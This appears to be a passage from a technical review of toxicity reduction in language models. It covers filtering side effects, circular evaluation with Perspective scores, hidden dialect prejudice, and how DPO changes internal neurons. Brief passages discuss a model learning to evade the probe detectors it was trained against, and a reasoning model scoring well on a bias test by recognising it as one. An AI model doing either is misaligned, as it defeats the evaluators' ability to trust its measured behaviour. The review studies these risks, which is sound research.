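Welbl and colleagues measured the side effects of data filtering with the language-modelling loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. A higher loss means the model is worse at predicting the text. The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the least toxic web documents, which makes each token about 16% less likely on average, and by 0.9 on the most toxic documents, which makes each token about 59% less likely.

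The filter was arguably meant to make the model worse at predicting abuse, but it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text about minorities. Before filtering, the model's loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors was almost the same for women (3.414) and men (3.412). Filtering raised the loss more for women. Among sentences about the ethnic groups tested, those about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it.

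Filtering also hurt the model's predictions of text by minorities. The model was already worse at predicting tweets in African-American English (a loss of 5.53) than tweets in the English typical of white Americans (4.77), and filtering widened the gap. The likely reason is that Perspective scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, but only 15.4% of the others. A filter based on those scores removes more of a dialect that already made up only 0.07% of the documents.

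Perspective's scores also made the filtered model look more toxic when prompted with tweets in African-American English than with other tweets, a difference that human ratings did not confirm. The model's toxicity probability, as measured by Perspective, was 0.22 for the African-American English tweets and 0.14 for the others. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each group and gave average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

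Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter can introduce a large bias while raising loss only slightly. Suppose a filter accepts each text x with probability c(x), which is never below ε. The filtered model then writes x with probability p(x)c(x)/Z, where Z is the overall acceptance rate. Since Z is at most 1, this probability is at least εp(x), so the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by no more than −(log ε)/n. With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the limit is 0.046, even if the filter rejects 99 out of every 100 texts about women.

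The optimal policy in reward training obeys a similar limit. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, every text keeps at least exp(−R/β) times its probability under the reference model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, a 100-token text could become 22,000 times less likely while its loss per token rose by only 0.1. Because the loss can change so little, developers who want to know whether their model still writes about gay people should count how often it does.

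### When the reward is also the judge

The DeepMind researchers used a separate classifier for their output filter so that Perspective would not both select the text and score it. Studies of reward training have often been less careful. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Large with PPO, using one minus the Perspective score as the reward. GPT-3.5 also marked passages in each text, which gave the policy additional rewards for individual tokens. They then used Perspective to score the trained model's outputs on 10,000 harmless prompts. The toxicity probability was 0.7%, compared with 52.0% for the untrained model and 4.4% for ordinary PPO.

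This is circular evaluation, the weakness also seen in Hugging Face's test, and using new prompts for the test doesn't remove it. If Perspective gives a contemptuous sentence a toxicity score of 0.1, the policy gets a reward of 0.9 for writing it, and the test then counts the sentence as harmless. The test repeats every error in the reward, so the error looks like success. Cao and colleagues hired people to rate the model's summaries in another experiment, but they report no human ratings of toxicity.

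A second problem with the 52.0% is that Cao and colleagues took it, along with the figures for the rival methods on GPT-2, from earlier papers, and the same untrained model later scored only 25.4%. If the new method's outputs were scored with a newer version of Perspective than its rivals' outputs, part of its lead came from the update. Their Llama 2 experiment is less exposed to this problem because they trained both versions themselves. The toxicity probability was 12.5% with PPO and 3.7% with the additional rewards.

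Troshin and colleagues checked their results with a second classifier. Their method is guided decoding, in which a reward model adjusts the probability of each token as the language model writes, so it involves no reinforcement learning, but the same check would work for a model trained with rewards. They graded the outputs with Perspective and then again with an openly available classifier built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The two classifiers agreed about which methods did better and that stronger guidance lowered toxicity. They disagreed about how much. For Llama 2 7B, these were the toxicity probabilities:

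| Strength of guidance | Perspective | RoBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2% | 25.6% |
| 50 | 2.2% | 13.9% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 3.0% |

Raising the strength from 10 to 300 made toxic continuations 46 times rarer by Perspective's scores, but only about 9 times rarer by the RoBERTa classifier's. RoBERTa spreads its scores more towards 0 and 1, so more of them cross the threshold of 0.5, even though its average maximum score at a strength of 50 was slightly lower than Perspective's (0.160 against 0.181). Without human ratings, we can't tell which percentage is nearer the truth. Under both classifiers, though, toxicity fell and the ranking of the methods was the same.

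### How Perspective became the yardstick

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. The tool was free, fast and needed no technical preparation, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have also used it to evaluate their models' outputs and remove harmful training data, according to an interview with Jigsaw's engineering manager in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

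Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. The team argues that this creates a circularity that extends beyond any one experiment, because if developers remove what Perspective flags from the training data and then grade the finished model with Perspective, the test can't reveal what the filter wrongly removed.

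Perspective's biases were known early, partly because Jigsaw was unusually open about them. Its researchers reported that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and the company ran a public competition to reduce such errors. Perspective is also biased between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. For German the bias is reversed. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) found that moderating by Perspective's scores would catch four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets.

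Perspective also ignores context, so a quoted slur scores much like one aimed at somebody. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that was missing from the published documentation. A chatbot's reply that turned abusive in its third paragraph could have received a perfect score.

### The same text with a different score

Slurs and coded language change, so it made sense that Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time. But researchers could not choose which version they used, and Jigsaw said it could not announce every update. Hartmann and colleagues illustrate the damage with *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023), which rescored text that others had already scored with Perspective.

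Around 10,000 of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that were labelled toxic in 2020 no longer counted as toxic in February 2023, while 232 that had been labelled non-toxic now counted as toxic. Both papers report a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts, but the counts in the original paper, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

They then rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that Stanford University researchers had put online about six months earlier. The scores of 13 models changed, which led to 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same. The least toxic models kept roughly the same ranks.

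Newer versions of Perspective generally gave lower scores to the same text, so a researcher who scores a new model today and copies the older models' scores from published papers will find an improvement even if there is none. A fixed correction won't solve this, because the size of the shift varies from method to method. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of UDDIA, a method published only months earlier, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it looked worse than before relative to the other methods they tested.

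Even researchers who rescore every output can get misleading results if they keep the old labels on the prompts. The "toxic" group then includes thousands of prompts that the current version of the scorer considers harmless. Models produce less toxic text in response to these prompts, which lowers the group's average and makes the models look safer than they would with up-to-date labels.

### After Perspective

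Jigsaw is closing Perspective on 31 December 2026 because, it says, advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool. It will not help users move to another one. After that date, nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective, so developers won't be able to compare a model trained in 2027 directly with GPT-2's published figures. They will have to find or regenerate GPT-2's outputs and score both models' outputs with a different classifier.

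To preserve part of Perspective's record, Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to see how a new classifier differs from Perspective, but it can't provide scores for new model outputs.

The same review discusses the main replacements without testing them, and each has a serious flaw:

- Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it inherits Perspective's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.
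- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. Users reach it through a name that always points to the latest model, so the scores can change without notice, as Perspective's did.
- Anyone can download Llama Guard and ShieldGemma and keep them unchanged. The user describes in a prompt what counts as a violation, which makes them more flexible, but two researchers with different prompts are measuring different things under the same name.

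Many users will ask a general-purpose language model instead. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, people recommended this when they learned of the closure. When one person said they had found Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate, another replied that it was already several versions out of date. A forum can easily switch to the new version, but in research each switch breaks the comparison with earlier results.

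Classifiers trained on social media can also be inaccurate on conversations between people and AI systems. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, reports that models trained on existing datasets of harmful content do poorly on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations of this kind. Language models given a written definition of toxicity may adapt better. But if a developer uses the same model to supply the reward and grade the result, the evaluation is as circular as it was with Perspective.

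Safety classifiers may also disagree with each other. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) ran the responses of five language models through four classifiers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Most pairs of classifiers scored below 0.20, partly because the classifiers detect different things, such as refusals or help with harmful requests. But even Perspective and a RoBERTa classifier trained to detect hateful language, which have similar purposes, had a kappa of only 0.33 on responses to RealToxicityPrompts and 0.08 on responses to ToxiGen, a set of statements about minorities. These figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because kappa also tends to be low when hardly any text is toxic.

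### How to check that toxicity really fell

A sound evaluation starts with a scorer that played no part in training. That rules out the reward model and any classifier that the developers used to filter the data, choose the settings or decide when to stop, since each of those choices favours models that the classifier scores well. The scorer should also be trained on different human judgments from those used for the reward model. The test by Faal and colleagues did not meet this condition, because its reward and its grading both relied on Jigsaw's data.

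*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes training a model against small detectors that read its internal activity, then testing it with two detectors held out of that training and two more trained from scratch afterwards. The held-out detectors show whether the model has merely learned to evade the ones it was trained against. The new detectors show whether toxicity can still be detected, even if its signs have changed.

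The tool that scores toxicity also has to stay the same. Researchers can keep a downloaded classifier constant by recording its version, the threshold and any prompt. For an online service, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model joins the comparison. If the control scores have changed, researchers need to rescore every earlier result.

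Human ratings are still necessary, because a second classifier may make the same mistakes as the first. Raters should see outputs from before and after training without knowing which are which, and the sample should include both low-scoring and high-scoring texts. It should include many low-scoring texts, because they make up most of a detoxified model's output, and even a small percentage of toxic texts among them would add up to a lot of unnoticed toxicity. In the DeepMind study, 105 of the 300 samples for each setting came from the lowest quarter of the scale. Even if raters had found none of those 105 toxic, the true rate among such texts could still have been as high as 2.8%, at the 95% confidence level.

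Clear instructions help too. Welbl and colleagues found that theirs left raters unsure how to rate quoted abuse, neutral reports of violence and rudeness towards Nazis. The work is also hard on raters. In the team's survey, 62% of them said it affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

The ratings should yield separate figures for false alarms and misses. Let a be the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, m the share of toxic texts that it misses, and t the true share of toxic texts. The share that it flags is

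f = (1 − m)t + a(1 − t), which gives t = (f − a) / (1 − m − a).

In the example of the 1,000 texts, a was 1% and m was 20% before training. The classifier flagged 8.9% of the texts, and the formula gave the correct answer, 10% toxic. After training, the classifier flagged 1.4%, from which the formula gave 0.5% with the old error rates, but the true share was 2.4%. Training had removed most of the toxic texts that the classifier could catch, so m had risen from 20% to 83%. Researchers therefore can't correct the score after training with error rates that were measured before it or published by the classifier's developer. They have to measure the error rates again on the trained model's output.

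Researchers can use existing test sets to look for both kinds of error. They can find false alarms by scoring harmless text that mentions minorities, quotes abuse or uses a dialect. XSTest covers a related problem by checking whether a model refuses harmless requests. Researchers can find misses by scoring the hateful statements in ToxiGen, many of which contain no slur or swear word. Welbl and colleagues recommend a separate test set for each type of toxicity, so that researchers can see a rise in one type even when swearing falls sharply.

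Even an accurate toxicity score can need interpreting. When Gugg and colleagues asked models to summarise toxic prompts instead of continuing them, the share of outputs that Perspective flagged rose from at most 6% to between 18% and 24% for four of the five models. The instructions told the models to capture the input's intent without omitting or rephrasing anything. Gugg and colleagues see the increase as a dangerous gap in existing tests, but a faithful summary of an insult will often contain the insult. Whether that is a failure depends on who asked for the summary and why, which a toxicity score can't reflect.

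## Veiled hostility and prejudice that the score does not see

Text can be hostile without containing hostile words. Congratulating a Black colleague on being "so articulate", or asking whether the new neighbours have ever seen a dishwasher, can be insulting even though the same words are common in friendly messages. To recognise the insult, a reader has to know the stereotype behind it, and sometimes who is speaking. A scorer that mostly counts bad words takes neither into account, so reward training doesn't discourage these insults.

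Prejudice in a model's decisions is even harder to detect. Suppose two people send a careers chatbot the same message in different dialects, and it suggests work as a cook to one and as an economist to the other. Neither answer is toxic, so even a perfect toxicity scorer would pass both. The reward r(x, y) is computed from one prompt and one response, so it misses prejudice that shows only when the responses to two prompts are compared.

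### The same message in two dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, looked for this kind of prejudice in 12 versions of five language models. They adapted a sociolinguistic method in which listeners hear the same message in two accents and judge the speakers. They mainly used 2,019 tweets in African American English (the dialect that Mire and colleagues call African American Language), each with a translation into standard American English. For example, one tweet about bad dreams contains the phrase "be feelin too real", which is translated as "feel too real". The prompts never mentioned race.

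The researchers put each tweet into a prompt such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be' and measured the probability of various adjectives as the next word. Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives the association score for a word w as the average, over all pairs, of

log [p(w | African American English tweet) / p(w | standard English tweet)].

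A positive score means that the model links the word more strongly with African American English. For comparison, the team also named the race openly and scored the same adjectives for "Black" against "white". These were the top five adjectives for three OpenAI models, of which only GPT-3 had no human feedback training:

| Model | Prompt names the race | Prompt shows only the dialect |
|---|---|---|
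| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The adjectives come from studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans picked the traits they thought typical of various ethnic groups. Hofmann and colleagues found that the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any those studies recorded for African Americans. The comparison is a little biased against the models, because the studies asked people openly about ethnic groups, and people may also judge a dialect more harshly than a group they are openly asked about.

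The team ran the same tests on other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and on text with random errors, and found that a general dislike of unusual English didn't explain the stereotypes. A single feature of African American English, such as "finna" for "about to", was enough to evoke them, and tweets with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

The models also linked the dialect most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Across the models, jobs associated with the dialect tended to have lower prestige. For GPT-3.5, the only model in that analysis trained with human feedback, this tendency was too weak to be statistically significant, partly because the model strongly associated the dialect with music and entertainment.

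In two further experiments, Hofmann and colleagues had the models decide imaginary trials in which a tweet was the defendant's only statement. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. The tweets had nothing to do with any court case, and the researchers compared only the probabilities of two words, such as "convicted" and "acquitted". The experiments therefore show that dialect influences a forced choice, but they do not show how a chatbot would answer if it could object that a tweet is no evidence.

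These figures combine the translated pairs with a second set of tweets whose meanings did not match, so differences in topic may explain part of the gap. The two sets gave broadly consistent results.

### Whether human feedback taught GPT-3.5 to hide its prejudice

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 on two measures to see what human feedback had changed. Stereotype strength is the average association score of the adjectives that people chose for African Americans in 1933, minus the average for all other adjectives. Favourability is a rating of the top five adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

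| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Strength, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favourability, race named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Both measures improved significantly when the prompt named the race, but neither changed significantly when the prompt showed only the dialect. The preprint concludes that human feedback "teaches the language models to mask their racist attitudes on the surface". The published version is slightly more careful and describes the training as obscuring the racism.

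Both wordings claim more than the results support. GPT-3.5 came from a later base model that OpenAI had also trained on computer code, and its later training included written demonstrations as well as rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. Each test also rests on only 18 measurements, too few to rule out a modest change in either direction. The gap between the open and the dialect-triggered stereotypes grew because the open ones became more positive. Masking would require a single attitude that the model used to express in both situations and now suppresses in one. The results are equally consistent with two separate sets of associations, only one of which the training changed.

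The association score can also stay nearly the same while a model's behaviour improves. Suppose a model continues the prompt with "lazy" 4% of the time after a tweet in African American English and 2% of the time after its translation. Training then penalises "lazy" in every context and makes it ten times less likely relative to other words. The probabilities fall to about 0.41% and 0.20%. The model now rarely calls anyone lazy, but the ratio is still about 2, so the score has barely changed.

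This example also suggests why the open stereotypes were easier to train away. A rater who reads "Black people are lazy" sees the group and the insult together and can reject the statement, but a rater who reads a tweet followed by "lazy" sees a judgment of one person. Whatever is happening inside the model, Hofmann and colleagues were right to warn that a developer who tests only the open stereotypes will conclude that the problem has gone.

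### Comparing a model with its own earlier version

Researchers can isolate the effect of preference training by doing the training themselves. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and two related methods, mostly on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then repeated the dialect tests. Before this training, the model already differed from those that Hofmann and colleagues had studied. It linked both very negative and very positive traits with African American English, and neutral traits with standard English. None of the methods changed this pattern much.

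With DPO, the association scores on the translated pairs rose by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031, so nearly every trait moved by about the same amount and their order barely changed. When the prompts named the race, the standard deviation was 0.232, so some traits moved much more than others. Training for three passes instead of one, or on other safety data, made little difference to the dialect results, and Mistral 7B changed even less than Llama. Translating 74,806 of the training examples into African American English shifted the scores towards the dialect but kept the pattern.

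This supports the claim that ordinary preference training leaves dialect prejudice unchanged better than the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 does, but it doesn't show that preference training can't reduce it. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that the harmlessness data wasn't designed to address covert bias, and they trained only a small set of added parameters. Meta's assistant version of Llama 3, which had far more training, came closest to treating positive and negative traits alike on the translated pairs, though it linked most traits of every kind with standard English.

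In one test, alignment even made indirect bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after Meta's alignment training. In the open version of the test, the model rated how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". In the indirect version, it matched "black" and "white" with "revolver" and "wallet". Alignment cut the biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% in the open version but raised them from 64.1% to 91.4% in the indirect one, where an unbiased model would score about 50%.

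The likely reason is that the aligned model processed "black" and "white" as colours. When the indirect prompts stated that they were colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as before. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it fell to 38.5%. Sun and colleagues argue that the model's restraint isn't triggered because the model doesn't represent the question as being about race. In the 8B version, they replaced the internal signals for the two words with signals from a prompt about race, and the biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model hides its views, since it would have to detect the subject first. It also makes the 91.4% less alarming as a measure of racism, because English uses "black" for many bad things that have nothing to do with people.

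### Where the gap has narrowed

In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions that the given facts can't settle, such as which of two people has trouble remembering things, so the right answer is "unknown". The prompt either named the people's groups or hinted at them, for instance by mentioning that one person has wrinkles. Bias scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no bias. In the eight models with downloadable weights, the average score was 0.05 when the prompt named the groups and 0.31 when it only hinted. When irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, replaced the hints, the models nearly always answered "unknown".

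The score multiplies how often a model gives an answer by how far its answers lean towards the stereotype. The eight models answered 13% of the questions when the prompt named the groups and 73% when it only hinted at them. Going by the averages, about 70% of those answers matched the stereotype in both cases. So these models seem to have learned to avoid answering when the prompt names a group, rather than to give less biased answers.

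The three commercial models were different. Hints raised the score of Claude 4.5 Haiku from 0.02 to 0.10, but the scores of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-mini fell slightly, to 0.03 and 0.09. GPT-5-mini still guessed in more than half of the hinted cases, but its guesses leaned only slightly towards the stereotype. Vedula and colleagues gave these models only 600 questions, and the developers haven't disclosed enough about the training to explain the difference.

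Prompting with fairness instructions and five worked examples also helped, cutting the average score of the downloadable models from 0.31 to 0.06. Caste was the exception and stayed at 0.23, perhaps because developers have paid much less attention to it than to gender, where the bias almost vanished.

Letting a model reason before it answers can narrow the gap too. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) adapts a psychological test that times how quickly people sort words into paired categories. In the adapted test, the model gets a list of words, such as "salary" and "wedding", and attaches one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, to each. A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means no bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) applies this test to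 15 stereotypes. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130, compared with 0.413 for GPT-4.1. Reasoning made no significant difference to the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B.

Reasoning did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between "cause" and bad events. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may draw on values the models learned in training. They also caution that a lower score may mean only that the model performs better on this particular test. A model whose reasoning identifies the task as a bias test would score well without making fairer hiring decisions.

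In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) still found dialect prejudice in the models they tested. They reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets and had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, most differences were small to moderate and favored standard English. Some of the gap may reflect style, since a casual tweet can fairly score lower for sophistication than a tidy translation.

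Showing the models both versions together increased the differences, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for uses such as ranking job applicants. Naming the dialects made the side-by-side bias worse in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model, so a model that holds back prejudice when a prompt names a race may not do so when it names a dialect.

### Sounding like a group or claiming to belong to it

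The user's own identity can also affect how a model replies. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. The user either stated an identity, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or gave the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

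Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white, while dialect brought refusals close to zero in the statistical model. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", but their counts suggest otherwise. Of Gemma's 1,743 refusals, only 38 were explicit policy refusals, and the user who claimed to be white received the most of these (15). The rest were mainly evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. There were 630 evasions for the user who claimed to be Black, 116 for African American English and 95 for standard English with no stated identity. Dialect therefore didn't get Gemma to answer anything it would not have answered in standard English. Adding a personal introduction seems to have confused Gemma about what it was supposed to complete, and more so when the user claimed to be Black.

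Replies to dialect users were also slightly more negative about their subjects than replies to the white profiles, by 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singlish on a scale from 0 to 1. A reply could be more negative without being toxic. In one example, users who stated a minority identity got a vague account of a politician's legal trouble, while dialect users were told that he had gone to prison. Because the study used a single invented instruction for each dialect, it gives only weak evidence that trained restraint depends on explicit identity words, though its results are consistent with those of *ImplicitBBQ*.

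### Training scorers on implicit examples

*Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that implicit toxicity written by language models was exceptionally hard for existing classifiers to detect, and that fine-tuning them on annotated examples helped. One method produced all the examples, and it did not cover every form of implicit toxicity, so a retrained classifier could still miss other kinds of insult. A more sensitive classifier may also raise more false alarms, for instance on sarcasm between friends. When the classifier's score is used as a reward, such errors can teach a model to avoid a subject, as the false alarms on identity words show.

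Training the scorer on pairs of sentences that differ only in their hostility could limit this problem, because it couldn't tell them apart by topic. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, built such pairs by having a language model paraphrase statements from ToxiGen and from a collection of implicit hate speech. They used the pairs to steer models away from toxic text, not to train a scorer. Pairs used to train a scorer would need careful checking. If the whole point of a sentence is a stereotype, a polite paraphrase with the same meaning still contains it, and labelling that paraphrase harmless would train the scorer to rate politely worded prejudice as harmless.

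Training a scorer on more toxic sentences would not teach it to detect the bias in the example of the cook and the economist. That requires a training signal that compares the answers to matched prompts. Kondapally and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning it to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard English one. The measured bias fell for only half of the traits, and the results were inconsistent when the model was given both versions together.

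Part of the disappointment may come from the measure, which divides the average difference between the two ratings by the standard deviation of the differences. If the average difference is 0.3 points and the standard deviation is 1, the measure is 0.30. If training then makes the two ratings identical in 90% of the pairs and leaves a one-point difference in the rest, the average falls to 0.1, but the standard deviation falls to 0.3, so the measure rises to 0.33.

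## What changes inside the model when toxicity falls

Training can make a model's text less toxic by deleting what the model has learned about insults, or by leaving that information in place and making the model less likely to use it. Both can produce identical text, so researchers have to examine the model's internal activations to tell them apart. They have done this most thoroughly for DPO. Some conclude that the training only masks what the model learned earlier, which is a stronger claim than their measurements support.

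### How a neuron makes a swear word more likely

For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to those numbers. GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, has 24 layers and a list of 1,024 numbers for each token. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block with 4,096 neurons. After the last layer, the model compares the list with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more likely that token is to come next.

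Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it responds, and a value vector v, which it adds to the residual stream. If x is the residual stream, the neuron's activation is

m = g(k · x),

where g leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. The neuron then adds m times v to the stream. Writing e for a token's stored vector and ignoring any effect on later layers, this multiplies the token's probability by exp(m(e · v)), before the model rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If e · v is 0.5 for a swear word, an activation of 4 makes the word about seven times as likely, compared with a word for which e · v is zero. An activation of zero has no effect, so a neuron can store a strong push towards swearing that rarely shows in the text.

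To find such neurons, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. The probe computes the dot product of the last layer's residual stream and a weight vector, W, and converts the result into a probability that the text is toxic. After training on Jigsaw comments, it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. That may be less impressive than it sounds, because a probe that labeled every comment harmless would also do well if most of the comments were harmless, as in Jigsaw's 2019 collection.

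A better check was to subtract a multiple of W from the residual stream while GPT-2 generated text. On 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that provoke extreme toxicity, the average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, and the model got only slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

Lee and colleagues then searched the value vectors of the model's 98,304 neurons and kept the 128 closest in direction to W. One of them promoted obscenities, another "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third "idiots", "stupid" and "smug". Not everything they promoted was abusive. One direction that the researchers extracted from the 128 vectors favoured "girlfriends" and words for women's bodies, so the probe had learned to treat some talk about women and sex as toxic.

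### What DPO changed in GPT-2

To train the model, Lee and colleagues created 24,576 preference pairs by continuing sentences from Wikipedia in two ways. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation by always choosing the most probable next token. The rejected continuation came from PPLM, a steering method that Welbl and colleagues had tested for reducing toxicity. Lee and colleagues instead used the probe to steer PPLM's output towards toxicity. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs because the model was no longer improving on held-out pairs.

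DPO lowered GPT-2's average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208. Given the opening "You are such a piece of", the model continued with an obscenity before DPO and with "work" afterward.

The model's parameters hardly changed. Lee and colleagues compared them before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was above 0.99 throughout the model, including for the toxic value vectors, which would still have promoted the same words if activated. However, the toxic neurons' activations were lower on the 1,199 prompts.

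The activations were lower because the residual stream had shifted, in a consistent direction, away from the region where these neurons respond. Lee and colleagues traced the shift to tiny changes in many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contributed to it because the function g gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation. Suppose 10,000 inactive neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training moves each value vector by −0.001 along the direction of the shift. Each neuron then adds 0.0001 in that direction, and together they add 1.

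Lee and colleagues concluded that the model's toxic capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed". When they reactivated seven of the toxic neurons in the trained model, toxicity returned to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model was no worse at predicting Wikipedia text. This confirms that the toxic vectors still worked, but it is weaker evidence that DPO had reduced toxicity by making them less active, because strengthening the same neurons would presumably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too.

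### Why the toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

If DPO works by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, then lowering only those activations should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with two to eight billion parameters. They trained each model with DPO on the same kind of pairs and scored its text with Detoxify.

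Their main tool was activation patching. They ran the DPO-trained model on the 1,199 prompts and recorded each neuron's average activation. Then they took the model from before DPO, fixed selected neurons at those averages, changed nothing else, and measured the toxicity of its text. The drop in toxicity shows how much of DPO's effect the selected neurons can produce on their own.

Patching the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction achieved 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. The original explanation was therefore incomplete even for GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues had based it on.

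To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron contributes along the probe's direction, which is its activation multiplied by how far its value vector points that way. DPO can lower this contribution in four ways. In this invented example, every value vector has a component of +1 or −1 along the toxic direction:

| Value vector points | Activation | Contribution to toxicity |
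|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity (+1) | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| Towards toxicity (+1) | −0.10 → −0.15 | −0.10 → −0.15 |
| Away from toxicity (−1) | 0.50 → 0.55 | −0.50 → −0.55 |
| Away from toxicity (−1) | −0.10 → −0.05 | 0.10 → 0.05 |

Each neuron lowers the total by 0.05, so the four together take it from 0 to −0.20. The account by Lee and colleagues covered only neurons like the one in the first row. In Llama, each of the four groups contained about a quarter of the neurons whose contribution fell. In GPT-2, where most neurons have negative activations, 90% of those whose contribution fell were in the second and fourth rows' groups.

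Finding all four groups isn't surprising in itself, because they cover every combination of signs and any neuron that lowers toxicity has to belong to one of them. The wide spread of DPO's effect is more informative. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO, and the rest contributed more. The total decrease and total increase were both large, and the fall in toxicity was the small difference between them.

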